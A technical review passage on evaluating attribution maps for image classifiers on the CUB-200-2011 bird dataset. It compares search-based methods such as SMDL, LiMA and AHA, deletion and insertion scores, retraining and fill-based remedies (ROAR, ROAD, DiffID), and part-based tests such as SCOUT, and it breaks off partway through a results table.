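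LiMA turns its ordering of regions into an attribution map by giving the first region a fixed value and working down from there. Each later region gets the previous region's value minus the absolute change in the sum of the consistency and collaboration scores when it joins the selection. A second region that greatly strengthens the evidence for a species therefore gets a lower value than one that changes nothing. The size of these gaps does not affect deletion or insertion scores.

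The table of LiMA's main bird results doesn't name the classifier. The paper's setup section lists a ResNet-101, a MobileNetV2 and an EfficientNetV2-M for the birds. Most of the table's rows repeat the 2024 ResNet-101 scores, so LiMA's scores in it are almost certainly for that network alone, not averages over all three. The separate table for misclassified birds names all three networks.

### The search on misclassified birds

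On the 400 misclassified photographs, Chen and colleagues also recorded how high the correct species' probability rose within the first $k$ restored regions. If $S_t$ is the selection after $t$ regions, this measure is

$$\max_{t\le k}\; p_c(x_{S_t}).$$

The table gives the averages for the ResNet-101. The columns limit the search to a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of the regions:

| Method | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
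|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSIC | 0.1709 | 0.2091 | 0.2250 | 0.2493 |
| RISE | 0.2406 | 0.3032 | 0.3316 | 0.3807 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.0083 | 0.0247 | 0.0574 | 0.2642 |
| SMDL, starting from HSIC | 0.2430 | 0.3519 | 0.3984 | 0.4513 |
| SMDL, 10 by 10 grid | 0.2020 | 0.4065 | 0.4908 | 0.5237 |
| LiMA, SLICO | 0.3683 | 0.5016 | 0.5501 | 0.6003 |
| LiMA, Segment Anything | 0.3874 | 0.4957 | 0.5975 | 0.7916 |

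In the 2024 paper, Chen and colleagues emphasise the last column, where SMDL's 0.4513 is 81% higher than HSIC's 0.2493. The first column is a better test of their claim that a few regions are enough, and in that column SMDL leads RISE by only 0.0024.

The last column also includes the intact photograph, so even a useless order scores at least the correct species' probability on that photograph. This probability averages at most 0.2493, because HSIC's score cannot be below it. Kernel SHAP's jump from 0.0574 to 0.2642 in the last quarter suggests that the average is not far below that limit, so much of HSIC's score may come from the intact photograph. Subtracting this average from the HSIC and SMDL scores would increase SMDL's relative advantage.

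Taking a maximum also favours SMDL because SMDL selects each step from many candidates. HSIC produces one fixed order, and the test takes the best of its steps. At each step, SMDL tries every remaining region and keeps the one with the highest objective, which includes similarity to the correct species. Suppose each masked copy of a photograph had an independent 1% chance of getting a high probability for the correct species for some reason unrelated to the bird. A fixed order with 25 steps would include such a copy 22% of the time. A search through 325 copies would encounter one 96% of the time and would tend to keep it. Real masked copies overlap a great deal, so the true effect is smaller, but in the same direction.

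The results for finer grids fit this explanation. With no starting map, going from a 5 by 5 grid to a 12 by 12 grid raised SMDL's highest confidence from 0.4514 to 0.5468, but its insertion score fell from 0.1708 to 0.1247 because the probability was lower along most of the curve. The search can try 10,440 selections on the finer grid instead of 325, which gives it more chances to find a high peak. Finer regions can also isolate useful evidence more precisely, so the higher peak is not necessarily due to chance.

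Most of SMDL's gain comes from its consistency term, which measures how well regions match the correct species. Removing that term lowers the highest confidence from 0.4513 to 0.2600, close to HSIC's score, while removing the collaboration term lowers it only to 0.4220.

A control for the peak of 0.4513 would be to run the same search for a third species, neither the correct one nor the one the network predicted. If the search also reached about 0.45 for a randomly chosen gull on a photograph of a sparrow, the peak would be a poor measure of evidence for the sparrow. The mislabelled photographs that Van Horn and colleagues found provide a natural version of this control, because their "correct" species is wrong.

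The 2024 paper calls the regions left dark at the peak the cause of the error. The follow-up, in places, more carefully calls the result "model-level counterfactual evidence", which means only that hiding those regions changes the output. Hiding other regions might also change it, and neither paper checks whether the search finds the only such set or the smallest one.

### A network trained on the scores

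SMDL and LiMA run a new search for every photograph. In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) instead train a neural network to produce maps with good deletion and insertion scores. Their method, AHA, needs training once for each classifier and then produces each map in a single pass. They tested it on ImageNet, mainly with the transformer ViT-B/16, but not on CUB-200-2011.

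Ordinary training can't use the two scores directly. Networks learn by measuring how a small change in each output affects the loss, but a small change in an attribution map usually leaves the order of the pixels the same. The scores then stay the same too, until two pixels suddenly swap places. Schinagl and colleagues replace the strict order with a soft one, in which a region might be 80% in first place and 20% in second. The masks become partly transparent, and the scores change smoothly with the map. The main part of the training loss is

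$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_{\text{del}}\,\text{Deletion} - \lambda_{\text{ins}}\,\text{Insertion},$$

with both weights set to 1.

They warn that training on single pixels could teach the network to exploit weaknesses of the particular classifier. To reduce this risk, they average the map over square regions and randomly change the size and position of the grid during training. They also add a loss term that penalises isolated peaks in the map. In taking these reasonable precautions, they acknowledge that a map's score can improve for the wrong reasons.

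The scores for ViT-B/16, averaged over black, average-colour and blurred fills, were:

| Method | Deletion | Insertion | Seconds per map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.2858 | 0.4982 | 0.014 |
| TIS | 0.1420 | 0.6381 | 1.167 |
| MDA | 0.1556 | 0.6112 | 13.645 |
| AHA | 0.1381 | 0.6112 | 0.016 |
| AHA, three further steps | 0.1215 | 0.6485 | 0.547 |

TIS scores patches by removing sets of them from the transformer's input, and MDA searches for the best-scoring map separately for each image. The last row shows AHA after three more training steps on the image being explained. These steps improve both scores, as expected from more direct optimisation.

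Schinagl and colleagues call deletion and insertion "proxy measures of explanation quality" and check their maps in other ways. AHA had the best combined score (0.555) on ROAD, a removal test that fills the gaps from the surrounding pixels and adds noise. TIS scored 0.543 and MDA 0.498. AHA's maps also matched human outlines of the objects about as well as MDA's did, but the ROAD result is more relevant because matching an outline is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

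Schinagl and colleagues also tested whether maps carry over from one classifier to another. On 5,000 photographs, the version of AHA trained for ViT-B/16 had a combined score (insertion minus deletion) of 0.715 on that network. A version trained for ViT-B/32, a related network with larger patches, still scored 0.650 on ViT-B/16, which they present as a strength because it could save retraining. This score is also higher than the 0.624 that MDA achieved by optimising its maps for ViT-B/16 itself, so maps can score well on a classifier that their method never used. The two classifiers may rely on the same parts of an object, or a good outline of the object may be enough for a high score.

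In another experiment, they retrained ViT-B/16 with a small white circle in every training photograph of sunglasses. The network then recognised all the sunglasses photographs that contained a circle. AHA, trained on the original network, at first highlighted the usual features of sunglasses and missed the circle. As it took further steps using the altered network, its maps shifted towards the circle. Here, optimising the score led AHA to the cause they had planted, but they show only example maps and give no success rate.

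### A definition or a proxy

Some researchers define faithfulness by the effect of removing regions. In the follow-up, Chen and colleagues say that a faithful map ranks influential regions highly, so that adding them back quickly restores the network's response and removing them sharply lowers it. They add that the choice between maps should rest on objective measures of faithfulness rather than human judgement, whereas Englebert and colleagues wanted visual inspection to decide. In one example that supports Chen and colleagues' view, a photograph of a clownfish, HSIC's map located the fish well, but LanguageBind, a model similar to ImageBind, did not respond when shown those regions. LiMA's map also included some of the background, and with those regions the model recognised the fish.

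On this definition, optimising the scores is legitimate, because a method that finds a lower deletion score has found a more faithful order. Approximate methods are unnecessary when there are few regions. Twelve regions have 4,096 possible selections, so a computer can run the network on all of them and work out the best order exactly, whereas SMDL's 25 regions have about 34 million selections per photograph. Comparing SMDL with the exact optimum on a few photographs divided into fewer regions would show how good its search is.

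Under this definition, however, one photograph can have two "most faithful" maps, because deletion and insertion can have different best orders. Changing the fill or region size can also change which map is most faithful, even though the network is the same. Anyone who accepts the definition has to specify the fill, regions and score, and explain why they suit the question being asked.

Most people who look at an attribution map want to know what the network relied on in the intact photograph. The scores are only a proxy for this, because the test measures the network's response to altered photographs. A search for high scores can therefore find maps that score well without showing what the network relied on. For example, it could exploit defects in the masked images, such as artificial edges. This objection is strongest for SMDL, which probably uses the same regions, fill and network in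 its search as in its test. If so, its score is not an independent check on its maps.

SMDL differs from older methods only in degree. RISE's random masking is already close to what the tests do. *Believe The HiPe* (2021) introduced another method that hides parts of the image, and expected it to score best on insertion because it alters the input much as the test does. A map can also improve on one score without any new information about the network. In *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (2019), blurring the finished maps improved their insertion scores and worsened their deletion scores.

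Changing the test after the search is one way to tell the two readings apart. SMDL could search with black fill and 25 regions, and the resulting order could then be scored with a blurred fill, a different grid, or removed areas that another program has filled in realistically. If SMDL still beat RISE, the search would have found something about the network that does not depend on one kind of damage; otherwise, it would mostly have adapted to the black patches. The ROAD result for AHA is favourable evidence of this kind. Neither the 2024 paper nor the follow-up reports such a test for the birds.

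As another check, researchers could train two bird classifiers to rely on different cues, for example by removing the backgrounds from one training set. A map optimised for the first classifier should score clearly worse on the second. If it scored equally well on both, it would probably reflect the bird's location more than the cues either classifier uses. Planting a cause is a stronger check, because the researcher knows in advance what the map should highlight.

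It would also help to increase the search effort gradually and track a measure that the search does not optimise. The follow-up contains some results of this kind for ImageBind, where that measure is μFidelity. When LiMA used 100 regions instead of 49, deletion improved from 0.1280 to 0.1199 and insertion from 0.7463 to 0.7492, but μFidelity fell from 0.3551 to 0.3291. However, the full greedy search improved all three measures over the faster two-ended search.

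## Whether deletion measures missing evidence or damaged images

SMDL and LiMA search for masks that lower the network's confidence. They keep such a mask whether the confidence fell because the bird's markings are gone or because the black patches disrupt the network's prediction. The deletion score has the same ambiguity for every attribution method, including those that don't search for masks.

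### Two reasons for a fall in confidence

Suppose a network gives the chipping sparrow a probability of 0.90 on an intact photograph and 0.20 after a black patch covers the bird's face. The patch may have hidden evidence the network used. But the training photographs contained no black patches, so the network may instead be responding badly because the patched photograph is out of distribution, meaning unlike the images it was trained on. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) argues that deletion can't tell these two causes apart without retraining the network.

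Let $p_0$ be the probability on the intact photograph and $p_1$ the probability with the patch. Let $p^*$ be the probability if something ordinary, such as a leaf, hid the face instead. Then

$$p_0-p_1=\underbrace{(p_0-p^*)}_{\text{lost evidence}}+\underbrace{(p^*-p_1)}_{\text{damage}}.$$

If $p^*$ is 0.25, lost evidence accounts for 0.65 of the 0.70 drop. If $p^*$ is 0.80, lost evidence accounts for only 0.10, and the patch itself causes the other 0.60. The deletion curve contains $p_0$ and $p_1$ but not $p^*$, so the score is the same in both cases.

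Damaging the image can also create false evidence. If a map outlines a sparrow perfectly, deleting all the pixels it highlights leaves a black, bird-shaped hole. A network trained on birds might classify the hole as a crow, which would lower the sparrow's probability.

When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs with the same kind of damage reached 63.53%. Most of the evidence was therefore still in the images, but the original network could not use it.

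This result shows that a collapse in accuracy is weak evidence that the removed pixels mattered. It does not show that damage causes 83% of the drop in every deletion test, because the new networks may have learned to use cues that the original network ignored, and removing 90% of the pixels at random is an extreme case.

### The UMAP test on the birds

Gomez and colleagues checked whether deletion and insertion produce out-of-distribution images on CUB-200-2011. They ran both tests on 100 photographs with a ResNet-50, altering each photograph in the order given by Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM. For each altered photograph, they recorded the network's representation, a long list of numbers computed from the image. They plotted these representations in two dimensions with UMAP, which tries to keep similar ones close together. They used the representations of 500 unmodified test photographs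 to stand in for the training data.

With 40% of the photograph masked, the points were already outside the cloud of normal photographs. As masking continued, they converged on a single point, because every fully masked photograph is the same black rectangle. Blurring also moved the points out of the cloud, but less far. Gomez and colleagues suggest this is because a blurred photograph keeps its coarse shapes and colours.

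The UMAP picture supports the claim that the network processes masked photographs differently from normal ones. It is weaker evidence of how large the difference is, because UMAP mostly preserves which points are neighbours and can stretch or shrink the gaps between groups. Distances between the original lists of numbers would be a better measure, especially for comparing masking with blurring, which appear in separate pictures.

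UMAP also can't distinguish damage from lost evidence. Every photograph in the dataset has a bird in it, so a natural photograph of an empty branch might also land outside the cloud. Gomez and colleagues note that classifiers assume there is an object to recognise, which deletion removes, and they suggest changing the tests so that an object always remains. A useful control would mask an equal area of background and leave the bird intact. If those images also landed outside the cloud, the black patches would be the likely cause.

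An unusual representation does not prove that the prediction is wrong. A network can still recognise a sparrow under a black patch, and many deletion curves stay high through the early deletions. The UMAP test shows that the ordinary reason for trusting the network's output no longer applies, but not that the output is meaningless.

### Scattered pixels

The shape of the removed area affects the damage as much as its size does. The first layer of a ResNet processes the image in small windows of 7 by 7 pixels. If the top-ranked pixels lie scattered at random, removing a few of them spoils many windows, whereas a compact block of the same size spoils only the windows that it touches. For a 224-by-224 image:

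| Removed | Windows affected by scattered pixels | Windows affected by one square block |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the image | 39% | 1.7% |
| 10% of the image | 99.4% | 12.5% |

The scattered figures follow from $1-0.99^{49}$ and $1-0.90^{49}$, because each window has 49 pixels. The first step of the RISE procedure removes about 1% of the image and leaves at least one black pixel in more than a third of the windows.

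Restoring scattered pixels to a black image has the opposite problem, because fewer than 1% of the windows are complete even with 90% of the pixels back. A compact block that covers only 10% of the image completes about 9% of them. A map of scattered pixels should therefore get a good (low) deletion score and a bad (low) insertion score, even if its ranking has little to do with what the network relied on.

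The leaderboard's disputed row for Integrated Gradients, 0.0728 on deletion and 0.0422 on insertion, fits this account. The account would also explain why reversing the pixel ranking would do even better on deletion. If the pixels at both ends of the ranking are scattered, removing them from either end first badly damages the image.

Other results fit less well. The Saliency method also produces scattered pixels, yet its insertion score on the same leaderboard is 0.6585. Chen and colleagues' later figures for Integrated Gradients do not show the pattern either. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues found the reverse with a ResNet-34 on ImageNet in *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023). Integrated Gradients scored 0.425 on deletion, worse than the 0.356 of a random order, and 0.489 on insertion, better than the random 0.355. They filled removed pixels with a mean value instead of black to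 soften the artificial edges, so their test may have damaged the images less.

Englebert and colleagues have a different explanation. They also found that Integrated Gradients did well on deletion and very poorly on insertion, even though they used a blurred copy as the fill, which makes much fainter specks than black does. They call the good deletion score trivial because gradient methods select the pixels that most affect the output. They take the low insertion score to mean that these pixels are necessary but not sufficient to explain the prediction. Image damage would then not be the reason for the difference between the scores.

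The scattered-pixel account therefore remains a hypothesis. It could be tested by shuffling the ranks of an Integrated Gradients map within small squares, for example 8 by 8 pixels. This would keep the scatter and the rough location of the important areas but destroy the exact choice of pixels. If the deletion score hardly changed, it would not depend much on that exact choice.

### When the two scores contradict each other

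Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *EvalAttAI*, found a much sharper conflict between deletion and insertion than the bird leaderboard shows. They tested six attribution methods on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10. With an ordinary ResNet-18, the rankings were:

| Rank | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM |
| 2 | SmoothGrad | Plain gradient |
| 3 | Gradient times image | SmoothGrad |
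| 4 | Guided Backpropagation | Guided Backpropagation |
| 5 | Plain gradient | Gradient times image |
| 6 | Grad-CAM | Integrated Gradients |

The deletion and insertion rankings have a Spearman correlation of −0.83, so methods that scored well on deletion tended to score poorly on insertion. For the other two networks in the experiment, one trained on noisy images and one that tracks its own uncertainty, the correlations are −0.89 and −0.71.

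Nielsen and colleagues also compared the maps with random noise. Every method except Grad-CAM did better than random on deletion, but only Grad-CAM did better on insertion. The researchers attribute this contradiction to the artificial pixels, which the networks never learned to handle, and conclude that the two scores may not measure faithfulness reliably.

Gradient methods beat random maps on deletion even though random maps also pick scattered pixels, so scatter alone can't explain the gradient methods' advantage. They may find pixels that carry evidence, or they may find the places where a wrong pixel disrupts the model most.

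The experiment's design also limits what it shows about the birds. The images are only 32 by 32 pixels, and the curves stop after 45% of the pixels. Nielsen and colleagues computed Grad-CAM from the network's first convolutional layer instead of the late layer most people use, so its maps may not look like the usual smooth blobs. Deletion and insertion can favour different pixel orders even on undamaged images, so disagreement between them does not by itself prove that damage is the cause.

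Their alternative, EvalAttAI, removes nothing. It adds a faint copy of the attribution map $a$ to the image $x$, several times over, and records how fast accuracy falls:

$$x_{s+1}=x_s+0.1\,a.$$

A steeper fall counts as greater faithfulness. On CIFAR-10 and three sets of medical images, only the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, consistently beat random noise. Nielsen and colleagues had expected the plain gradient to be the most faithful method, but the test's design nearly guarantees that result, because the gradient is by definition the direction in which a small change to the image alters the output fastest. Adding a RISE map to a photograph would mostly brighten the bird, and it is unclear why brightening the bird should show whether the network relied on it.

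### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed a more direct remedy, ROAR ("remove and retrain"). It computes a map for every training and test image, replaces the top-ranked pixels with the average colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. The new network has learned that the fill is uninformative, so a large drop in accuracy suggests that the removed pixels held information. A smaller drop than random removal causes suggests a poor map.

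"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" tested 18 variants of attribution methods on ImageNet, on food photographs and on Birdsnap, another collection of bird photographs. For each variant, the study removed the top-ranked pixels at five levels, from 10% to 90% of the image, and trained five new networks on the altered images at each level, or 450 networks per dataset. On all three datasets, removing the pixels ranked highest by the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation lowered accuracy less than removing random pixels. Without retraining, the same three methods had appeared to work. VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which combine many noisy estimates, did far better than random.

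ROAR separated the attribution methods more clearly than the opposite test, which keeps the top-ranked pixels and removes the rest. Networks retrained on the images from that opposite test had similar accuracy whichever method ranked the pixels. This suggests that a good insertion score is easy to get once the network has adapted to the fill that replaces the removed pixels.

Hooker and colleagues support retraining with an artificial example in which they knew the informative inputs. Each example has 16 inputs, and only the first four carry information about the label:

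$$x=\frac{a\,z}{10}+d\,\eta+\frac{\varepsilon}{10},\qquad y=(z>0).$$

Here $z$ determines the label, $a$ is nonzero only in its first four places, $\eta$ is a random number that affects all 16 inputs, and $\varepsilon$ is separate noise for each input. The inputs were removed in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as though the informative inputs had been removed first. With retraining, it stayed level until only the four informative inputs were left.

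Under the formula, however, the original model can depend on the 12 uninformative inputs. They reveal $\eta$, so a fitted model can use them to cancel the noise in the other four, and a least-squares model generally does. Removing them then disrupts a calculation that the original model performs. After retraining, the model can cancel the noise with the four informative inputs alone. Deletion without retraining therefore correctly showed that the original model depended on the 12 inputs, while retraining showed that the task can be done without them.

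The main objection to ROAR as a test of faithfulness is that the network it scores is not the one that produced the maps. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that a drop in accuracy still makes it very likely that the removed inputs mattered to the original network. *GANMEX* (2020) objects that ROAR indicates the key features of the dataset more than those of one particular network. For example, a bird network might rely entirely on the water behind an albatross. If the water were removed, the retrained network would use the bill instead and accuracy would hardly change, so a map that faithfully highlighted the water would score poorly.

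ROAR also can't score a single map, because it needs maps for the whole dataset. If a bird has the same white bar on both wings, accuracy may not fall until both bars are removed.

### Holes that reveal the class

Retraining introduces another error, which *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) calls class information leakage. If the removed pixels form the outline of a pelican, a retrained network can learn to recognize pelicans from the shape of the removed area. Accuracy then stays high, and the attribution map gets a bad score because it traced the bird closely.

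Rong and colleagues tested this by training a ResNet-18 on the masks alone. On CIFAR-10 it reached almost 80% accuracy with the masks from one version of Integrated Gradients, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images. They also trained a small network to detect which pixels had been replaced, and it made almost no mistakes when the fill was a fixed colour.

Leakage makes some ROAR results hard to interpret. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that networks retrained on CIFAR-10 kept their original accuracy until 70% of the pixels chosen by Integrated Gradients were removed. Either these pixels did not matter, or the retrained networks could use the pattern of removed pixels to recover the missing information.

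Retraining also rewards maps for being smooth. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, whose revised version appeared at a 2026 workshop, compared two kinds of random removal on the CUB-200 birds. One removed scattered pixels and the other a single rectangle. Neither used any information about the network. The accuracy after retraining was:

| Share removed | Scattered pixels | One rectangle |
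|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 30% | 72.7% | 43.8% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 70% | 67.7% | 17.1% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

Lower accuracy after retraining means a better ROAR score, so the random rectangle looks like a far better explanation than the random pixels. This is because a retrained network can infer a missing pixel from its neighbours but can't infer a bird's missing head. Without retraining, removing scattered pixels can sharply reduce accuracy, which favours scattered maps. Retraining may therefore replace a bias towards scattered maps with a bias towards smooth ones.

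Song and colleagues then blurred finished attribution maps without using the network or the photographs. Blurring lowered the retrained network's accuracy, and so improved the ROAR score, in 76 of 81 comparisons across three datasets. The effect was especially strong on the bird images. Results were inconclusive only for Grad-CAM, perhaps because its maps are already smooth.

They show with a two-pixel example how a score can improve while a map loses all its information about the model. Each pixel is randomly 0 or 1, and the label equals the first pixel. Half of the models point to the first pixel and half to the second, and the map reports which. Removing the marked pixel and retraining leaves 75% accuracy, because the first pixel is still visible half of the time. If every map instead marks the first pixel, accuracy falls to 50%, which is chance. The ROAR score therefore improves, even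 though the map no longer depends on the model.

Blurring a real map can't add information about the network, but it can remove noise, so the blurred map's pixel ranking may better reflect what the network used. Song and colleagues therefore claim only that a better ROAR score is not, by itself, evidence of a more informative map.

### Filling holes from their neighbours

Rong and colleagues' own remedy, ROAD ("remove and debias"), keeps the original network and makes the holes harder to detect. It replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of the eight pixels around it:

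$$x_{i,j}=\tfrac16\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours})+\tfrac1{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours}).$$

If some neighbours are missing too, their values are unknowns in the same set of equations, and ROAD solves for all of them together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network can't detect the filled pixels by their exact averages.

On CIFAR-10, Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods by removing the most important pixels first and then by removing the least important first. With a single fill, the second order is the insertion test run backwards. They used Spearman correlations to compare the rankings:

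| Rankings compared | Fixed colour | ROAD's fill |
|---|---|---|
| The two removal orders, no retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| The two removal orders, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| With and without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Changing only the fill turned two unrelated rankings into fairly similar ones. It also made retraining largely unnecessary, which cut the time to evaluate one method from 3,903 seconds to 33. Rong and colleagues found similar results on food photographs.

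These results are good evidence that the fixed fill caused much of the disagreement, but weaker evidence that ROAD's ranking is correct, since two tests can agree because they share a bias. Song and colleagues found that blurring a map improved its ROAD score in 78 of 81 comparisons, slightly more often than with ROAR. The formula suggests that this happens because ROAD gives an isolated missing pixel almost its original value back. It therefore repairs the damage from scattered removal partly by restoring the removed evidence. A scattered map ends up removing very little, while a missing sparrow's head becomes a smooth smear.

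An image with a smear in place of the bird's head doesn't look like a natural photograph either. Rong and colleagues acknowledge that some inconsistencies remain, and mention that a network trained to generate images could fill the holes more realistically. But on bird images, such a network might paint a plausible new head, which would add new evidence for some species.

### Training with masked images

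Another way to make masked photographs familiar to a network is to include them in its original training. Hooker and colleagues' argument for ROAR, that a fill is uninformative only if the network has learned to treat it as uninformative, applies here too. A network trained on photographs with black patches over random parts of the birds, always with the correct label, should learn to rely on whatever remains visible.

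Training a single network on masked images takes far less computation than ROAR, because that network can serve for every attribution method and every amount of removal. The test scores the same network that produces the maps. If the training masks are random, their shapes carry no information about the species, so using them would not help the network classify the birds.

Gomez and Mouchère trained some of their bird networks this way and report better agreement between photographs, but that does not show that the damage is gone. A direct check would repeat the UMAP test on the retrained network or, better, measure the distances between its representations.

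The objection to masked training is that it changes what the network relies on. If the head is masked in many of the sparrow images used for training, the network may learn to use wings and tails as well. Masked training therefore suits someone who can choose how to train a classifier, but it doesn't help explain one already in use.

### Subtracting one score from the other

Yang and colleagues leave the network alone and try to cancel the damage instead. Their measure, DiffID, compares two images that have lost the same share $\delta$ of their pixels. One keeps the top-ranked pixels and the other loses them:

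$$\psi(\delta)=F(\text{least important }\delta\text{ removed})-F(\text{most important }\delta\text{ removed}),$$

where $F$ is the network's output. Damage that affects both images equally drops out of the difference. The published definition has a slip, because it removes the least important pixels in both cases. The two images would then be identical and the score always zero.

If both images use the same fill, the area under $\psi$ is exactly the insertion score minus the deletion score, which Englebert and colleagues had already proposed. Subtracting the columns of Yang and colleagues' ImageNet results gives:

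| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.000 | −0.001 |
| Plain gradient | 0.214 | 0.312 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.203 | 0.064 |
| Expected Gradients | 0.263 | 0.267 |
| Adversarial Gradient Integration | 0.300 | 0.253 |
| Their own method, LPI | 0.312 | 0.290 |

The random order scores zero, as it should. Yang and colleagues write that LPI consistently outperforms the other methods, but the plain gradient has the larger difference on ResNet-34. The gradient's deletion score on that network, 0.175, is the same as LPI's on VGG-16, so it may be a copying error.

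Subtraction does protect against the scattered-pixel problem. The leaderboard's Integrated Gradients row has a good deletion score but a difference of −0.031, about what a random order would get. However, a difference near zero could mean either that the map is useless or that the test destroyed the image so quickly that no order of those pixels could have scored well.

The cancellation also depends on both images being equally damaged. Two images with the same number of black pixels may not be, if the patch covers the sky in one and the bird in the other. Yang and colleagues accept that DiffID does not completely remove the effect of unfamiliar images, and claim only that taking the difference helps to neutralise it.

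### Whether different metrics agree

If deletion and similar metrics measured faithfulness, they should broadly agree about which maps are good. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019), using CIFAR-10, one network, four attribution methods and an edge detector that ignores the network. They compared three measures: removing the most important pixels first, removing the least important first, and correlating each pixel's attribution with the effect of changing that pixel alone. For each measure, they tried replacing pixels with the average colour and with random colours.

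Tomsett and colleagues borrowed their approach from psychological testing, where a test is reliable if it gives consistent results and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Reliability is necessary for validity but doesn't guarantee it. They checked whether the methods rank in the same order on different images, whether an image that scores well with one method also scores well with the others, and whether different measures agree about the same maps.

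"Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics" found that faithfulness measures varied a great deal between images, changed with details such as the fill, and could be unreliable for individual saliency maps. The measures also did not appear to capture a single underlying property. A method reported as the most faithful may therefore rank first because of the measure chosen.

Damage could make a score look more reliable on one of these checks. If the network's confidence collapsed on some photographs as soon as anything was missing but withstood heavy masking on others, every attribution method would get low deletion scores on the fragile photographs and high ones on the robust photographs. The scores would be consistent across methods because they measured the photograph's fragility rather than the quality of the map. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* uses this check for its new metrics.

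### The case for the deletion score

Deletion has these problems, but unlike most of the alternatives, it needs no human annotations and tests the actual network. ROAR and masked training reduce the effect of damaged images by changing the network, so someone who has to explain a particular classifier may be better off with an imperfect test of that classifier.

Deletion also applies the same procedure to every method. If every method replaces the same number of pixels with the same fill, some of the damage is common to all of them and does not affect their ranking. This is most true of maps with a similar texture. Grad-CAM and RISE both produce smooth maps, so comparing them is safer than comparing either with Saliency. Scoring all the maps over the same regions is safer still, because each method then removes equally large pieces. Deleting those regions in random order shows how far confidence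 falls from the same kind of damage, and only a map's improvement over this random baseline counts in its favour.

The insertion score also helps. Damage usually lowers confidence in both tests, so it can easily explain a low deletion score but not a high insertion score. The leading methods in Chen and colleagues' comparison have insertion scores above 0.72, which means the network gave the correct one of 200 species a high probability on images with large parts missing. Black patches are unlikely to produce that by accident, although a search through hundreds of masked images is more likely to find one where they do.

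## Testing attribution maps against bird parts and planted causes

Deletion and insertion scores both come from the network's output on altered images, so when they disagree, the benchmark offers no way to tell which is right. Other tests compare a map with an answer obtained without using those outputs. On bird images, the answer may be the outline of the bird, a background that experimenters tied to the label, or the inner workings of a network that they built by hand. As experimenters control more of the setup, the answer becomes more certain, but the setup becomes less like a ResNet-101 trained on photographs.

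### Overlap with the bird

The easiest answer to obtain is the bird's position, which CUB-200-2011 gives as a box. A method's score in the pointing game is its share of hits (highest points inside the box) over $N$ photographs:

$$\text{Pointing}=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big[\arg\max_i a_{n,i}\in B_n\big].$$

Here $a_{n,i}$ is the attribution of pixel $i$ in photograph $n$, $B_n$ is the set of pixels in the box, and the square bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. This uses only one pixel of each map. The energy-based pointing game uses all of them and measures the share of the attribution that falls on the bird:

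$$\text{Energy}=\frac{\sum_{i\in B}a_i}{\sum_i a_i}.$$

A third measure, intersection over union, keeps only the attributions above a threshold. It then divides the area they share with the box by the total area that they and the box cover.

A box around a bird also contains some background. *AIM* (2025), which uses masking to make networks easier to interpret, computes the energy score with pixel-level outlines of the CUB birds instead.

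Overlap scores need a baseline as much as deletion scores do. If the box covers 40% of a photograph, a random pixel is a hit 40% of the time, and a uniform map has an energy score of 0.40. A map that always peaks in the middle of the image would probably do better, because photographers tend to centre the bird.

None of these formulas includes the network's output, so overlap measures plausibility unless a separate experiment shows that the network uses the bird, for instance because its predictions stay the same when the background changes. Even then, overlap can only detect maps that highlight the background, because a map that highlights the tail gets a full score even if the network used the bill.

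### SCOUT and the parts that separate two species

The part positions allow a finer test. Wang and Vasconcelos (2020), in *SCOUT*, explain why a network chose one species rather than another, such as a cardinal rather than a summer tanager. Their method multiplies three attribution maps:

$$d = a_A\cdot(\max a_B-a_B)\cdot a_s.$$

The map $a_A$ is for the predicted species, $a_B$ is for the alternative, and $a_s$ is for the network's confidence. The product is high only where the image supports the predicted species, does not support the alternative, and is easy to classify.

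To grade the result, Wang and Vasconcelos work out which parts distinguish the two species. For each species $c$ and part $k$, the dataset's attributes give a distribution $\phi_c^k$, for example over throat colours. The dissimilarity of species $a$ and $b$ at that part is

$$\alpha_{a,b}^k=\exp\!\big(\mathrm{KL}(\phi_a^k\Vert\phi_b^k)+\mathrm{KL}(\phi_b^k\Vert\phi_a^k)\big),$$

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much one distribution differs from another. The Laysan albatross has a white throat and a yellow bill, while both are black in the sooty albatross, so the throat and the bill count as correct answers for that pair. Precision is the share of the annotated parts inside the highlighted region that are correct. Recall is the share of all the correct parts that the region contains.

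The SCOUT paper compared its method with an older one by Goyal and colleagues, which searches exhaustively for matching features in two photographs. The alternative species was either chosen at random or taken from a weaker network's prediction, which tends to be a similar bird.

| Network | Alternative species | Precision, Goyal | Precision, SCOUT | Recall, Goyal | Recall, SCOUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
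| VGG-16 | random | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
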